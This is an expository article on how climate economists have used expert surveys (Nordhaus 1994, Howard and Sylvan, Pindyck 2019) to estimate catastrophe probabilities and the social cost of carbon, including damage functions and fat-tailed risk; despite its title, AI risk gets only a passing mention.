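# Expert surveys of catastrophe probabilities in climate economics and in AI risk

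## Why economists asked experts for probabilities

Asking experts is a way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has no past cases. Climate economists have done this since the early 1990s. William Nordhaus of Yale interviewed 19 people about the economic damage from global warming for a 1994 study, and Robert Pindyck of MIT collected several hundred usable answers to an online questionnaire for a 2019 study. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers now ask colleagues and forecasters similar questions, often about the probability of human extinction.

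The experts' answers are subjective probabilities, which are numbers for how strongly a person believes something will happen when there is no frequency to count. Economists use such numbers reluctantly. Pindyck (2015) admits in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* that economists often build models precisely to avoid relying on opinion. He and others turned to opinion because their existing models had a gap.

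### Integrated assessment models and the social cost of carbon

An integrated assessment model (IAM) is a computer model that links emissions, temperature and the economy. It uses a forecast of economic growth to project emissions, then estimates how much carbon dioxide they add to the atmosphere and how much that raises the temperature. An equation called the damage function converts the temperature rise into a loss of output. The modeller also includes the cost of cutting emissions and a rule for weighing future losses against present ones. Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, counts six elements in all.

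Some IAMs model particular technologies and impacts in detail. Others are highly aggregated and serve mainly to calculate emission paths and carbon prices (Weyant 2017, *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change*). The best known aggregated model is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which Nordhaus developed around 1990. DICE is small, with 12 behavioural equations and about 240 lines of code, and it simulates a thousand years in five seconds (Nordhaus 2017, *Integrated Assessment Models of Climate Change*).

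The main number governments want from these models is the social cost of carbon (SCC), the harm in dollars from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. A modeller runs the model once, adds a ton to this year's emissions, runs it again, and sums the differences in consumption over all later years. Later losses are given less weight according to a discount rate, the percentage by which a dollar's present value falls with each year of delay. Regulators in the United States needed an SCC because a federal appeals court had ruled in 2008 that the value of cutting emissions was "certainly not zero". *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Metcalf and Stock 2017) describes how a government working group then produced one. The group ran three models on five economic scenarios, with 10,000 draws each, for every discount rate it considered. Its 2016 revision put the cost of a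 ton emitted in 2020 at $12 with a 5% discount rate, $42 with 3% and $62 with 2.5%.

### Inside one damage function

The damage function is the weakest link in the chain, and the original DICE shows why. Roughgarden and Schneider (1999), in *Climate Change Policy*, retrace how Nordhaus built it. He began with an estimate that 3°C of warming would cost the United States 0.25% of its income. That left out much that is hard to price, such as damage to ecosystems, so he raised the figure to 1%. Poorer countries depend more on farming and have less means to adapt, so he raised it again, to 1.33% of output for the world as a whole. Finally, since damage probably grows faster than temperature, he assumed that it grows with the square:

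loss = 0.0133 × (warming / 3)²

Only the 3°C point is based on an estimate, and most of that estimate is Nordhaus's own adjustment. The curve's values at higher temperatures follow from the exponent. Pindyck asks why the exponent should not be three, and the table shows how using three changes a curve through the same 3°C point.

| Warming | Loss of world output, squared | Loss of world output, cubed |
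|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 6°C | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| 10°C | 14.8% | 49.3% |

No data favour one column over the other. Nordhaus acknowledges that damage studies generally stop at about 3°C.

Even the squared curve's larger losses look mild once economic growth is included. Martin Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, applied a later version of the DICE curve to 10°C of warming and got a 19% loss of output. If the economy grows at 2% a year for two centuries, output ends up 55 times today's level without warming and 44 times with it, which is equivalent to growing at 1.9% a year instead of 2%. Yet Weitzman cites an estimate that beyond about 11 to 12°C of warming, more than half of today's population would live in places where heat stress would sometimes kill after about six hours of exposure. He adds that Nordhaus meant the curve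 only for low temperatures.

The second gap is that the function returns only one loss for each temperature, without a probability, so nobody can tell from it how likely the world is to lose a quarter of its output.

### When the tail decides the average

The missing probability matters if extreme outcomes are likely enough to affect the average, and Weitzman, a Harvard economist, argued that they may be. A tail probability is the probability of an outcome at the extreme end of a distribution. As outcomes get worse, this probability falls exponentially or faster in a thin tail, such as that of the bell curve, and more slowly in a fat tail.

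Weitzman's example uses climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. He drew one fat-tailed and one thin-tailed curve, both with a 50% chance of exceeding 3°C and a 15% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. The chances of exceeding 6°C are still fairly close, at 6% on the fat-tailed curve and 2% on the thin-tailed one. For 10°C, they are 1.4% and about 7 in 10 million, a ratio of 20,000 to one. Past observations provide considerable evidence about the middle of the distribution and almost none about which of these tails is right. Weitzman thinks this ignorance itself fattens the tail, because someone who is unsure which distribution is correct has to average over several, and the average spreads out at the ends.

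The expected loss is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. The tail dominates this sum if harm rises faster with warming than probability falls. On Weitzman's fat-tailed curve, the chance of exceeding a given warming drops about eightfold each time the warming doubles. If harm grows with the square of warming, it rises only fourfold per doubling, so each doubling contributes half as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the far tail adds little. If harm grows with the fourth power, it rises sixteenfold, so each doubling contributes twice as much as the one before, and the worst cases account for most of the expected loss.

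Weitzman himself says that a fat tail for temperature is not enough for the argument to hold. Welfare losses must also rise steeply and have no effective ceiling. In his 2009 "dismal theorem", losses have no ceiling because the standard welfare formula assumes that the value of an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Taken literally, the theorem implies that society should give up all its output to remove the risk.

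Pindyck (2012) objected in *The Climate Policy Dilemma* that the infinity disappears once one caps that value. He also compared three temperature distributions with the same mean and spread, and asked how much consumption people should give up to keep warming below 3°C. The thin-tailed distribution gave the highest answer, because the others put less probability on warming of 5°C to 8°C. But he assumed mild damages, about 3% of GDP at 4°C, so his result is what one would expect from Weitzman's condition.

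Weitzman replies that a cap replaces infinity with a large number that depends on where the cap is set. He illustrates this with a deliberately crude calculation. Americans' ordinary choices about risk and money imply that a life is worth roughly 200 years of average income. Suppose 10°C of warming would amount to the death of humanity, and greenhouse gases reach a level at which his fat-tailed curve gives that much warming a 1 in 20 chance. Each person should then pay about ten years' income to avoid the risk. On the thin-tailed curve, the chance is 0.64%, and each person should pay little more than one year's income. Weitzman calls the exercise "extraordinarily nonrobust". It is useful here because it shows that the amount changes almost eightfold depending on a probability that nobody can measure.

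### The case for asking directly

Pindyck accepted that catastrophe is what matters for policy, but doubted that any integrated assessment model (IAM) could help analyze it. In 2012 he suggested that economists settle for rough subjective probabilities of a catastrophic outcome, and compared the problem to judging the risk of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Analysts of that risk also had no data or reliable models and worked from what seemed plausible, but their work still helped governments weigh arms control agreements.

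A year later, Pindyck wrote more bluntly that the damage functions in most IAMs are "completely made up, with no theoretical or empirical foundation". Modellers can respond by giving each doubtful parameter a range of values and running the model thousands of times. Pindyck replies that the ranges are also guesses, and so is the shape of the equation. Changing the parameter values doesn't change that shape, so a squared curve stays squared in every run and the results never cover the cubed one.

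His main argument for a survey follows from this: a model already contains the modeller's opinions, so using one doesn't avoid relying on opinion. In the original DICE, those opinions are the step from 0.25% to 1.33% and the choice of a quadratic function. A reader of the final SCC sees neither. Pindyck (2018), in *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited*, complains that a complex model "throws a curtain over our lack of knowledge", whereas a survey shows many people's opinions and how much they disagree.

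His 2015 article gives a hypothetical answer. An expert might see a 20% chance of a 10% fall in GDP fifty years from now, a 10% chance of a 30% fall and a 5% chance of a 50% fall, leaving a 65% chance of no catastrophe. The expected loss is 7.5% of GDP, and a third of it comes from the 50% fall. Because each probability and loss is listed separately, readers who disagree with the result can see which number they dispute.

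A survey of catastrophe probabilities still leaves economists to choose a discount rate, which Pindyck blames for most of the difference between Nordhaus's SCC of $11 and the British economist Nicholas Stern's SCC of more than $200. More fundamentally, Pindyck suspects that the economic impact of warming may be unknowable, and if it is, experts do not know it either. Their answers would still be a useful record of informed opinion, but close agreement among them would not prove them right.

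### The case for keeping the models

Metcalf and Stock defend the models on practical grounds. An official SCC has to be transparent and replicable, and it has to survive political pressure and challenges in court. They think a panel of experts would meet these requirements poorly, especially if its members could not use IAMs. That last objection does not apply to Pindyck, who says explicitly that experts may base their opinions on IAMs.

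When a survey lets respondents rely on existing models, several may take their view of damages from DICE, which assumes that damages rise with the square of warming. The survey will then count that one assumption several times, and the result will look like agreement.

Models have two practical advantages, which are the stronger part of the defence. As Nordhaus stresses, a modeller has to use the same path of economic growth for emissions and for damages, whereas a person answering a questionnaire can easily assume fast growth in one answer and slow growth in the next. A model also lets researchers change one assumption and see the result. When Roughgarden and Schneider replaced only the damage estimates in DICE, using those of the economists Samuel Fankhauser and Richard Tol, the recommended carbon tax doubled. When Dietz and Stern gave DICE steeper damages, an effect of warming on economic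 growth and an allowance for climate risk, the recommended controls on emissions became strong, rather than the modest ones for which the model had been known. The estimated social cost of carbon (SCC) also rose sharply in the revision that Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) presented in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*.

Pindyck could cite the same results as proof that a modeller can get almost any answer. Both readings are fair. The experiments show which inputs drive the SCC but not what those inputs should be, which is a reason to put expert answers into models instead of choosing between the two. Howard and Sylvan (2016) propose using expert opinion to calibrate IAMs. *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets* updates DICE with, among other changes, a range of discount rates recommended by experts, and finds emission paths in line with the UN targets. Pindyck's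 own method is closer to this approach than his rhetoric suggests, since he also puts expert answers into a model, though a very simple one. For the probability of catastrophe itself, however, both camps have to rely on somebody's judgement.

### Collecting and summarising the answers

There are two main ways to collect such judgements. In expert elicitation, experts state their beliefs as probabilities through a structured procedure, usually an interview with follow-up questions. The interviewer can find out what a respondent took "catastrophe" to mean, or point out that two answers conflict. An expert survey, in the strict sense, is a questionnaire that each person answers once, without an interview or follow-up. It reaches far more people for the same money, but nobody can correct a respondent who misreads a question. Writers often do not distinguish between the two. Pindyck's 2018 draft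 had the keyword "expert elicitation", while the published version, *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (2019), has "expert survey", which fits a questionnaire better.

Either way, the researcher has to summarise a spread of estimates. Suppose five experts put the chance of a disaster at 0%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 42%.

- The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number, here 10%.
- The median is the middle answer when all stand in order, here 2%.
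- A trimmed mean is an average taken after dropping the highest and lowest answers, here about 2.7%.
- A percentile is the value below which a given percentage of a distribution lies, so that 90% of it lies below the 90th percentile.

One worried expert accounts for most of the difference between 2% and 10%. Dropping that expert's answer as an outlier may remove either a mistake or the only response that took extreme outcomes seriously.

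## Nordhaus's 1994 interviews and the surveys that followed

Nordhaus's *Expert opinion on climate change* (1994) reported on long interviews with 19 people: ten economists, four other social scientists and five natural scientists or engineers. The interviews also let him compare his own damage estimate for his DICE model with theirs.

Nordhaus described three futures: 3°C of warming by 2090, 6°C by 2175 and 6°C by 2090. The two 6°C futures differ only in speed, so comparing the answers shows whether respondents thought fast warming was worse than slow warming. For each future, he asked for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of their estimates of lost world output. The estimates were to include harm that national accounts leave out as well as ordinary economic losses.

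Nordhaus also asked directly for the probability that warming would cause a lasting loss of at least 25% of output, about as much as the world lost in the Great Depression.

### The answers

One climate scientist declined to give figures. *Economists’ erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (Keen, Lenton and colleagues, 2021) quotes a comment in which he marvelled that economists could turn "a single global number" for temperature into an estimate of economic loss. Roughgarden and Schneider reprint the other 18 respondents' estimates for two of the three scenarios.

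| Middle estimate of lost output | 3°C by 2090 | 6°C by 2090 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 18 | 3.6% | 10.4% |
| Median of all 18 | 1.9% | 5.5% |
| Lowest and highest answers | 0% and 21% | 0.8% and 62% |
| Mean, natural scientists | 13.0% | 38.5% |
| Mean, environmental economists | 6.6% | 13.3% |
| Mean, others (mostly mainstream economists) | 1.5% | 3.9% |

The mean estimated loss for 3°C of warming depends heavily on two respondents. The 18 estimates add up to 64.2 percentage points, and the two highest, 21.0% and 16.3%, make up 58% of that. Without the three highest and three lowest answers, the mean falls from 3.6% to 1.8%. No respondent gave a figure between 3% and 5%, the range that contains the overall mean.

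Answers to the catastrophe question were even more lopsided. *The Wisdom of the Economic Crowd* (Howard and Sylvan, 2016) reports that for 3°C by 2090, the mean probability of losing a quarter of output was 4.8% and the median was 0.5%. If 18 people answered, their probabilities add up to about 86 percentage points, and the lower nine can account for at most 4.5 of them, so nearly all of the 4.8% comes from the more worried half. A 4.8% chance of a 25% loss is an expected loss of 1.2% of output, almost as much as all the damage DICE assumed at 3°C. Using the median instead gives an expected loss of about 0.1%.

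The speed of warming mattered mainly to respondents who already expected large losses. The median estimated loss from 6°C of warming was 4.7% if the warming took until 2175 and 5.5% if it came by 2090. The mean rose much more, from 6.1% or 6.7% (later accounts differ) to 10.4%.

Most respondents, optimists and pessimists alike, thought their best guess was more likely to be far too low than far too high. Each respondent gave a low, middle and high estimate for each of the two futures in the table, which makes 36 sets. Roughgarden and Schneider found that in 27 of these sets the high estimate was further from the middle estimate than the low one was.

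### The gap between disciplines

The natural scientists' average for 3°C is almost nine times that of the mostly mainstream economists, but it comes from at most three people. Keen and colleagues put the gap in expected damages at 30 times, citing a remark by Nordhaus about eight economists from outside environmental economics. The reprinted middle estimates rule that out. The eight lowest answers for 3°C average 0.8%, so no group of eight can have averaged less, and the natural scientists' 13.0% is under 16 times that. Nordhaus's sentence is about the potential for a "calamitous outcome", so his factor of 30 may refer to the catastrophe question. If it does, the disciplines differed more on the probability of catastrophe than on their middle estimates.

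Part of the gap comes from disagreement about what counts as a loss. Leaving aside the most extreme answers, Roughgarden and Schneider found that people who expected more damage also expected a larger share of it to fall outside the national accounts. One economist told Nordhaus that he ignored the value of species existing for their own sake: "I don't care about ants except for drugs." An ecologist could agree with him about how many species will die out and still give a much higher damage estimate, a difference that better evidence about the climate would not resolve.

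### How the answers entered models

Nordhaus used the survey to test how sensitive DICE was to uncertain damages. He kept his own estimate at the centre of the range and summarised the experts' answers with a trimmed mean that left out the three highest and three lowest. Roughgarden and Schneider objected that this removed every natural scientist who had given figures. Although he dropped the same number of people from each end, the three highest answers at 3°C add up to 42.3 percentage points and the three lowest to 0.6.

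As an alternative, they kept all 18 respondents. They fitted a probability curve, which could be asymmetric, to each respondent's low, middle and high estimates, then averaged the curves with equal weights. For 3°C of warming, the combined curve gave a chance above 10% of losing more than 10% of output. For 6°C by 2090, it gave a 4% chance of losing half of output.

Next they drew a loss at 3°C and a loss at 6°C from the combined curves, fitted a damage function through the two points, ran DICE with it and recorded the optimal carbon tax. They did this a thousand times. In the original DICE, the optimal 1995 tax was $5.24 per ton of carbon. The median across the new runs was $22.85 and the mean was $40.42 (about $11 per ton of carbon dioxide). Nearly a quarter of the runs were below the original figure, and the top 5% were above $193.

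The experts' higher average damage estimate accounts for about a third of the increase from $5 to $40. The other two-thirds comes from using the whole spread of their estimates rather than only the average, because in DICE a severe damage function raises the tax by far more than a mild one lowers it.

The survey also offers some evidence on the exponent of the damage function, which DICE had assumed to be two. A curve through the experts' average middle estimates has an exponent of 1.53. As a group, they expected more damage than Nordhaus did at 3°C and 6°C, but expected it to accelerate more slowly as temperatures rose. Because the curve uses only middle estimates, it doesn't show how fast damage grows in the worst cases.

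Yohe (1996), in *Exercises in hedging against extreme consequences of global change*, asked how much a small chance of extreme damage should change near-term policy. He followed a design from a modelling group that included Nordhaus. In the expert survey the group used, the average loss within the worst 5% of the distribution was 7.8 times the median. Yohe therefore raised his model's damage at 3°C from 1.6% to 12.5% of output, gave the higher figure a 5% probability, and assumed that governments would learn in 2020 which figure was right. On his middle emissions path, the best tax for 2020 rose from about $8 to $18 per ton of carbon.

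He also combined high damage with high climate sensitivity, each with a 5% probability. If the two are independent, the probability that they occur together is 0.25% and the tax is about $14. If they always occur together, the probability is 5% and the tax is $25. Separate estimates of the two quantities cannot show which case is closer to the truth, so an interviewer would have to ask about the combination.

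### One catastrophe question, several probabilities

The electricity-industry researchers Stephen Peck and Thomas Teisberg built the answers to the catastrophe question into a model called CETA. Their version left out gradual damage. In each period, warming determined the chance of a large loss, and one loss did not affect the chance of another.

Gjerde, Grepperud and Kverndokk (1998), in *Optimal Climate Policy under the Possibility of a Catastrophe*, included gradual damage as well and made the catastrophe permanent. In their model, the risk at any moment is zero at the 1990 temperature and rises with the 1.5th power of warming since then. They scaled this risk so that the chance of a catastrophe by 2090 without climate policy was 4.8%, the mean answer in Nordhaus's survey. They concluded that this possibility is a major reason to cut emissions even if there is no gradual damage.

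The calibration has two weaknesses. Using the median would have made the probability about a tenth as large. The model also applies the probability to a different event from the one the experts judged. Nordhaus asked about losing 25% of output, but in one of the main scenarios welfare drops to zero permanently, and in another it returns to its 1990 level even though the world economy would otherwise grow almost 21-fold by 2230. People who gave 4.8% for a repeat of the Great Depression would presumably have given a lower figure for either outcome.

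Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer used the survey for DICE-99. They estimated what people would pay to avoid a catastrophe and added that amount to ordinary damage. Keen and colleagues report that Nordhaus set the probability at 0.6% for 3°C by 2090 and 3.4% for 6°C by 2175. The first figure is close to the survey's median and one-eighth of its mean. Multiplying it by a 25% loss gives an expected loss of 0.15% of output. But Nordhaus also assumed strong risk aversion, and with his other assumptions, people would pay 1% of output to avoid the catastrophe, about half of all the damage he estimated at 3°C.

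Catastrophe remained a large part of the damage estimate in later versions of DICE. Ackerman, Stanton and Bueno (2010) point out in *Fat tails, exponents, extreme uncertainty* that in DICE-2007 it accounted for a loss of 1.2% of output at 2.5°C, out of total net damage of 1.77%. They complain that the model turned an uncertain disaster into a fixed annual cost, which they call a guess. A user of DICE-2007 would see a smooth curve and could not tell that two-thirds of the damage at 2.5°C was an allowance for a rare event.

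By 2013 the standard version of DICE had dropped the separate catastrophe term. In a later review of 27 damage studies, Nordhaus added 25% to the quantified damages to cover omitted effects, and estimated a loss of about 2% of income at 3°C. This proportional allowance is easy to apply, but unlike the catastrophe term, it doesn't include a probability that experts could dispute.

### Pooling and its critics

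A more basic objection is that these answers should not have been averaged at all. Roughgarden and Schneider cite several researchers, including the physicist David Keith and Paté-Cornell (1996, *Uncertainties in global climate change estimates*), for the view that estimates from experts who work from different theories should be presented separately rather than combined. Averaging makes sense when experts agree on how the world works and differ only in how they read the evidence, because their individual errors may then cancel out. It makes less sense when one group thinks a modern economy is mostly sheltered from the weather and the other thinks it depends on ecosystems that may fail. At least one of those views is badly wrong, and an average of the two groups' estimates doesn't reflect either view.

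Roughgarden and Schneider accept the warning but pool the answers anyway, because some of the groups consisted of only a few people. They publish the group results alongside the pooled ones and say that the combined curve is not a consensus. Another reason to pool is that a government can set only one carbon tax, so somebody eventually has to combine the estimates, even if only by choosing which group to believe.

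Averaging the experts' middle estimates gives a mean loss of 3.6% at 3°C of warming but hides their disagreement. Averaging their probability curves preserves it, because the pessimists' large losses remain in the tail, weighted by the share of experts who predicted them. But giving every expert equal weight is still a choice, and it makes the result depend on who was surveyed. Giving each of the three disciplinary groups equal weight instead would raise the mean loss from 3.6% to 7.0%.

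Keen and colleagues go further and call the exercise a survey of non-experts. They note that Nordhaus was one of his own 19 respondents, that eight of the economists worked mainly outside environmental economics, and that nobody encouraged respondents to stay within their own field. They also accuse Nordhaus of obscuring the split between disciplines with reassuring summaries, such as one respondent's verdict that the effect of 3°C would be "small potatoes". That is a little harsh, since their evidence of the split comes from his own article. In 2014, however, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, left out the split when it plotted the mean of 3.6% as a single point on a chart of damage estimates.

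Whether the respondents were experts depends on the question. Predicting lost output requires knowing what happens to rainfall, ice and heat, and also how farms, firms and migrants respond. Few people know both, so keeping only the climate scientists would leave a panel that knew too little about the economic response. A better design would address the complaint about people straying outside their field by asking climate scientists to judge the chance of physical changes and economists to judge the resulting losses. Researchers have tried something close to this by taking scientists' probabilities that parts of the climate system would pass a tipping point, a threshold beyond which change becomes abrupt or irreversible, and putting them into the DICE model. According to Keen and colleagues, this raised the social cost of carbon more than eightfold.

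### Larger surveys

Two decades after the interviews, Howard and Sylvan (2015), in *Expert Consensus on the Economics of Climate Change*, put some of the same questions to a much larger group. They looked for everyone who had published on climate change in a leading economics or environmental economics journal since 1994. Their 15-question online survey, which involved no interviews, reached 1,103 people, and 365 completed it, though not all of them answered every question.

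| For 3°C of warming by 2090 | 1994 interviews | 2015 questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of output, mean | 3.6% | 10.2% |
| Loss of output, median | 1.9% | 5.5% |
| Chance of losing 25% or more, mean | 4.8% | 22% |
| Chance of losing 25% or more, median | 0.5% | 10% |

Howard and Sylvan interpret the increase as a change in expert opinion. Some of it probably is, but the two groups were quite different. The 2015 respondents had all published on climate change, so the fairest comparison may be with the environmental economists of 1994, whose mean loss estimate was already 6.6%. Two-thirds of those invited in 2015 did not reply, and more worried people may have been more likely to respond. Respondents who had published in general economics journals put the chance of catastrophe at a mean of 11.3% and a median of 5%, about half the overall figures. Even these figures are far above the 1994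 results, so differences in who responded are unlikely to explain the whole increase.

The questionnaire also had no interviewer to catch contradictions. Some respondents, for example, predicted a loss of 30% as the most likely outcome but gave only a 10% chance of losing more than 25%. When Howard and Sylvan fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, they had to discard about a quarter of the responses for such inconsistencies. The wording may have contributed, since respondents were asked for a "median/50th percentile estimate" of a probability, which is hard to grasp even for an economist. The headline mean of 22% still includes the inconsistent answers.

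When Howard and Sylvan put only the mean loss from the results into the 2013 version of DICE, its social cost of carbon for 2015 rose from $23 to $113 per ton of carbon dioxide. Adding the chance of catastrophe raised it further, to $197 with one of the curves they tried. They tested five types of curve, some fat-tailed and some thin-tailed. With the fat-tailed curves, DICE often gave absurd results or could not be solved, so they reported costs only for the thin-tailed ones.

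Howard and Sylvan's survey could not show which type was right. Respondents gave a most likely loss and the chance of losing at least 25%, and many curves fit both numbers but give different chances of losing 50% or 80%. Howard and Sylvan regretted not asking for a maximum loss. Asking about a second threshold would also have helped, because two points on the tail give some idea of how quickly it falls.

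In 2021 the same pair ran a bigger survey, with 738 respondents, that covered several paths of warming and economic growth. On average, respondents expected a loss of at least 4% of GDP on every path, with smaller losses if warming was slower or the world richer. They thought extreme damage was much more likely at 5°C or 7°C.

Both surveys covered only economists, so neither could test the split Nordhaus had found. A 2026 report by the University of Exeter and the think tank Carbon Tracker drew on 68 climate scientists, compared with the handful of natural scientists in Nordhaus's interviews. But measuring the gap requires asking both professions the same questions, as Pindyck did in 2019.

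## Pindyck's 2019 questionnaire

Pindyck asked economists and climate scientists the same questions about a large loss of world output within 50 years. Nordhaus had fixed the amount of warming in advance, as had Howard and Sylvan, but Pindyck left it open, so a 20% loss counted equally whether it came from extreme warming with moderate damage or from moderate warming with extreme damage.

### Who answered, and what they were asked

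In November 2015 Pindyck searched a database of academic publications for ten years of work on climate change and found about 50,000 items. He kept the most cited tenth in five research areas, found email addresses for 6,833 authors and contacted them in March and April 2016. About 1,000 replied. He discarded about 400 replies as incomplete or nonsensical, which left usable answers from about 9% of the people he emailed. These respondents included 329 climate scientists, 183 economists and 80 people who claimed both kinds of expertise.

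The questionnaire took about ten minutes. It defined GDP broadly, so that losses would include illness, social unrest and damage to ecosystems. Respondents gave:

- the growth rate of emissions over the next 50 years under "business as usual", meaning that governments take no further steps to cut them
- the most likely loss of world GDP in 2066 and in 2150
- the probability that climate change would reduce world GDP in 2066 by at least 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%
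- the growth rate of emissions that would bring the probability of a 20% loss close to zero
- a discount rate
- their confidence in these answers, from 1 to 5.

The questionnaire's introduction mentioned that emissions growth might fall to about 2% a year under business as usual. The average answer was 2.3%, and Pindyck notes that respondents largely agreed. Some of this agreement may be because they had all read the 2% figure.

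### The average social cost of carbon

An expert can't say what one extra ton of carbon dioxide will do to the economy, so a survey cannot ask for the usual SCC directly. Pindyck calculates an average over a large programme of cuts instead:

average SCC = present value of the losses avoided by removing the tail / discounted tons of emissions cut to remove it

If every ton costs the same to cut, this is the highest cost per ton at which the whole programme pays for itself. Pindyck illustrates the method with a hypothetical expert.

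| Loss of GDP in 50 years | Probability | Contribution to expected loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 0 |
| 2% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.5 |
| 10% | 6% | 0.6 |
| 20% | 5% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 4% | 2.0 |

The expected loss is 5.1% of GDP. The two worst outcomes have a combined probability of 9% but contribute 3.0 of the 5.1 percentage points, or about 60%. The calculation then has four steps.

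1. Remove the 20% and 50% losses and scale up the other probabilities so that they total 100%. The expected loss falls from 5.1% to 2.3%, a saving of 2.8% of GDP in year 50.
2. Extend the saving to all other years. Pindyck assumes that losses start at zero and climb towards a ceiling, reaching 39% of it by year 50 and 78% by year 150. World GDP starts at $75 trillion and grows at 2% a year. With a discount rate of 4%, the total saving is worth $89 trillion today.
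3. Add up the cuts. Emissions start at 33 billion tons a year and would grow by 2% a year, but the expert thinks that shrinking them by 2% a year would remove the tail. Discounted at 4%, the growing stream adds up to 33 / (0.04 − 0.02) = 1,650 billion tons, and the shrinking one to 33 / (0.04 + 0.02) = 550 billion. The difference is 1.10 trillion tons.
4. Divide $89 trillion by 1.10 trillion tons, which gives $81 per ton.

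If the cost per ton is constant, discounting tons has the same effect as discounting the cost of the cuts. It also makes the average SCC less sensitive to the discount rate, because a higher rate reduces both the benefit and the discounted tons it is divided by. When Pindyck raises the rate from 2.5% to 6%, the benefit falls from $712 trillion to $27 trillion, but the average SCC only falls from $121 to $65.

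The division also has a drawback, because an expert who thinks a catastrophe is harder to prevent lowers the estimate. If emissions had to shrink by 5% a year to remove the same tail, the average SCC would be $69 instead of $81. Pindyck compares his results with the US government's figure of about $40, but that figure is the harm from one additional ton rather than an average.

### The results

Pindyck first calculated an SCC for each respondent who had answered enough questions. He fitted probability curves to each person's answers and used the best fit. For everyone, he assumed a 3% discount rate and 2.3% emissions growth under business as usual, so the differences between SCCs come from opinions about damage and about the emissions cuts needed to prevent it.

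| Group | Respondents | Most likely loss of GDP in 2066 (mean) | SCC per ton (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 386 | 10.8% | $291 |
| Economists | 113 | 8.6% | $174 |
| Climate scientists | 220 | 12.1% | $316 |
| North America | 170 | 11.5% | $285 |
| Europe | 158 | 11.5% | $284 |

About a third of the individual estimates are below $100, many are spread between $100 and $700, and a few exceed $1,000, so the mean of $291 doesn't describe a typical respondent.

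The gap between the professions is narrower than in Nordhaus's 1994 survey. Pindyck's climate scientists put the most likely loss 1.4 times as high as his economists did. In Nordhaus's survey, natural scientists expected about twice as much damage as environmental economists, the group most comparable to Pindyck's economists.

Pindyck also fitted single curves to the pooled answers of 534 respondents. These curves give about a 26% chance of losing at least 20% of world GDP within 50 years. That is close to the mean in Howard and Sylvan's 2015 survey, which was 22% for a loss of 25%, but far higher than in Pindyck's own pilot. *Taxes, Targets, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Pindyck 2016) reports pilot answers from 11 of the 20 people he asked. Their mean probability of a 20% loss was 5.6% and their median was 2%. Three of the 11 accounted for four-fifths of the sum of the probabilities. Pindyck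 calculated an SCC of $82 from these answers, and later cited $101 for the published version of the pilot.

### Why the groups change places

Pindyck used three distributions for the pooled estimates: the thin-tailed gamma, the intermediate lognormal and the fat-tailed Fréchet. The choice affects some groups far more than others.

| SCC per ton from pooled answers | Thin tail | Intermediate | Fat tail |
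|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | $209 | $278 | $295 |
| Economists | $149 | $262 | $348 |
| Climate scientists | $200 | $260 | $270 |
| Confident respondents (3 or higher) | $108 | $135 | $138 |
| Confident respondents, more outliers removed | $67 | $84 | $86 |

With the fat-tailed curve, economists have a higher SCC than climate scientists, the reverse of the individual results. Judging by the formula, this comes from the discount rates and emissions forecasts, which the pooled estimates average separately for each group, rather than from greater worry among economists about the extreme tail. Economists chose a lower discount rate than climate scientists (2.7% against 3.1%) and expected slower growth in emissions (2.0% against 2.4%), and both differences raise the SCC.

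Solving Pindyck's formula backwards gives the benefit that each group's answers imply. Removing the tail saves 2.6% to 6.1% of GDP in year 50 by economists' answers, depending on the curve, and 7.2% to 9.7% by climate scientists' answers. If both groups had the common rates from the individual estimates, the SCC would be roughly $85 to $195 for economists and $235 to $320 for climate scientists, which restores the original order.

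The same check undermines the low figures for confident respondents. Pindyck suggests that a reader who gives more weight to economists and to confident respondents, and also removes outliers, should settle on an SCC of about $80. He attributes the confident group's lower SCC to its members usually giving lower probabilities of extreme outcomes. But in the version with more outliers removed, the group's average discount rate was 2.58% and its forecast for emissions growth was 2.48%, so discounted emissions shrink by only about 0.1% a year. They add up to about 33 trillion tons, a thousand years of emissions at the current rate, and dividing by so large a total makes the SCC small whatever respondents think about catastrophe.

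When the formula is solved backwards, this group's answers imply that removing the tail saves about 8% to 10% of GDP, compared with 5% to 9% for all respondents after the same trimming. With the common rates, the group's SCC would be roughly $200 to $300. These figures are approximate because the published averages are rounded, but the $67 to $86 range is poor evidence that confident experts worry less about catastrophe.

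The average SCC is also more sensitive to the discount rate than it appears in the worked example. In the example, emissions and GDP both grow at 2%, so the effects of a discount rate close to 2% largely cancel out. They no longer cancel when the two growth rates differ.

### The shape of the tail

The three curves fit the pooled answers almost equally well, each explaining between 37% and 38% of the variation. Respondents disagree too much for any smooth curve to pass close to most of their answers. But the probabilities that Pindyck's fitted parameters imply for each curve diverge once losses exceed 20%.

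| Chance of losing at least | Thin tail | Intermediate | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of GDP | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 50% of GDP | 3% | 8% | 12% |
| 80% of GDP | 0.06% | 2.4% | 6.3% |

Pindyck asked about five thresholds, which improved on Howard and Sylvan's single one, but the answers didn't settle Weitzman's question of whether the tail is fat. They are compatible with probabilities of an 80% loss that differ by a factor of about 100.

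The SCC differs much less between the thin and fat tails, by about 40%. Pindyck counts losses in proportion to GDP, so an 80% loss is only four times as bad as a 20% loss, and he caps losses at 99%. If harm rises more steeply than lost GDP, as Weitzman assumed, the shape of the tail matters far more.

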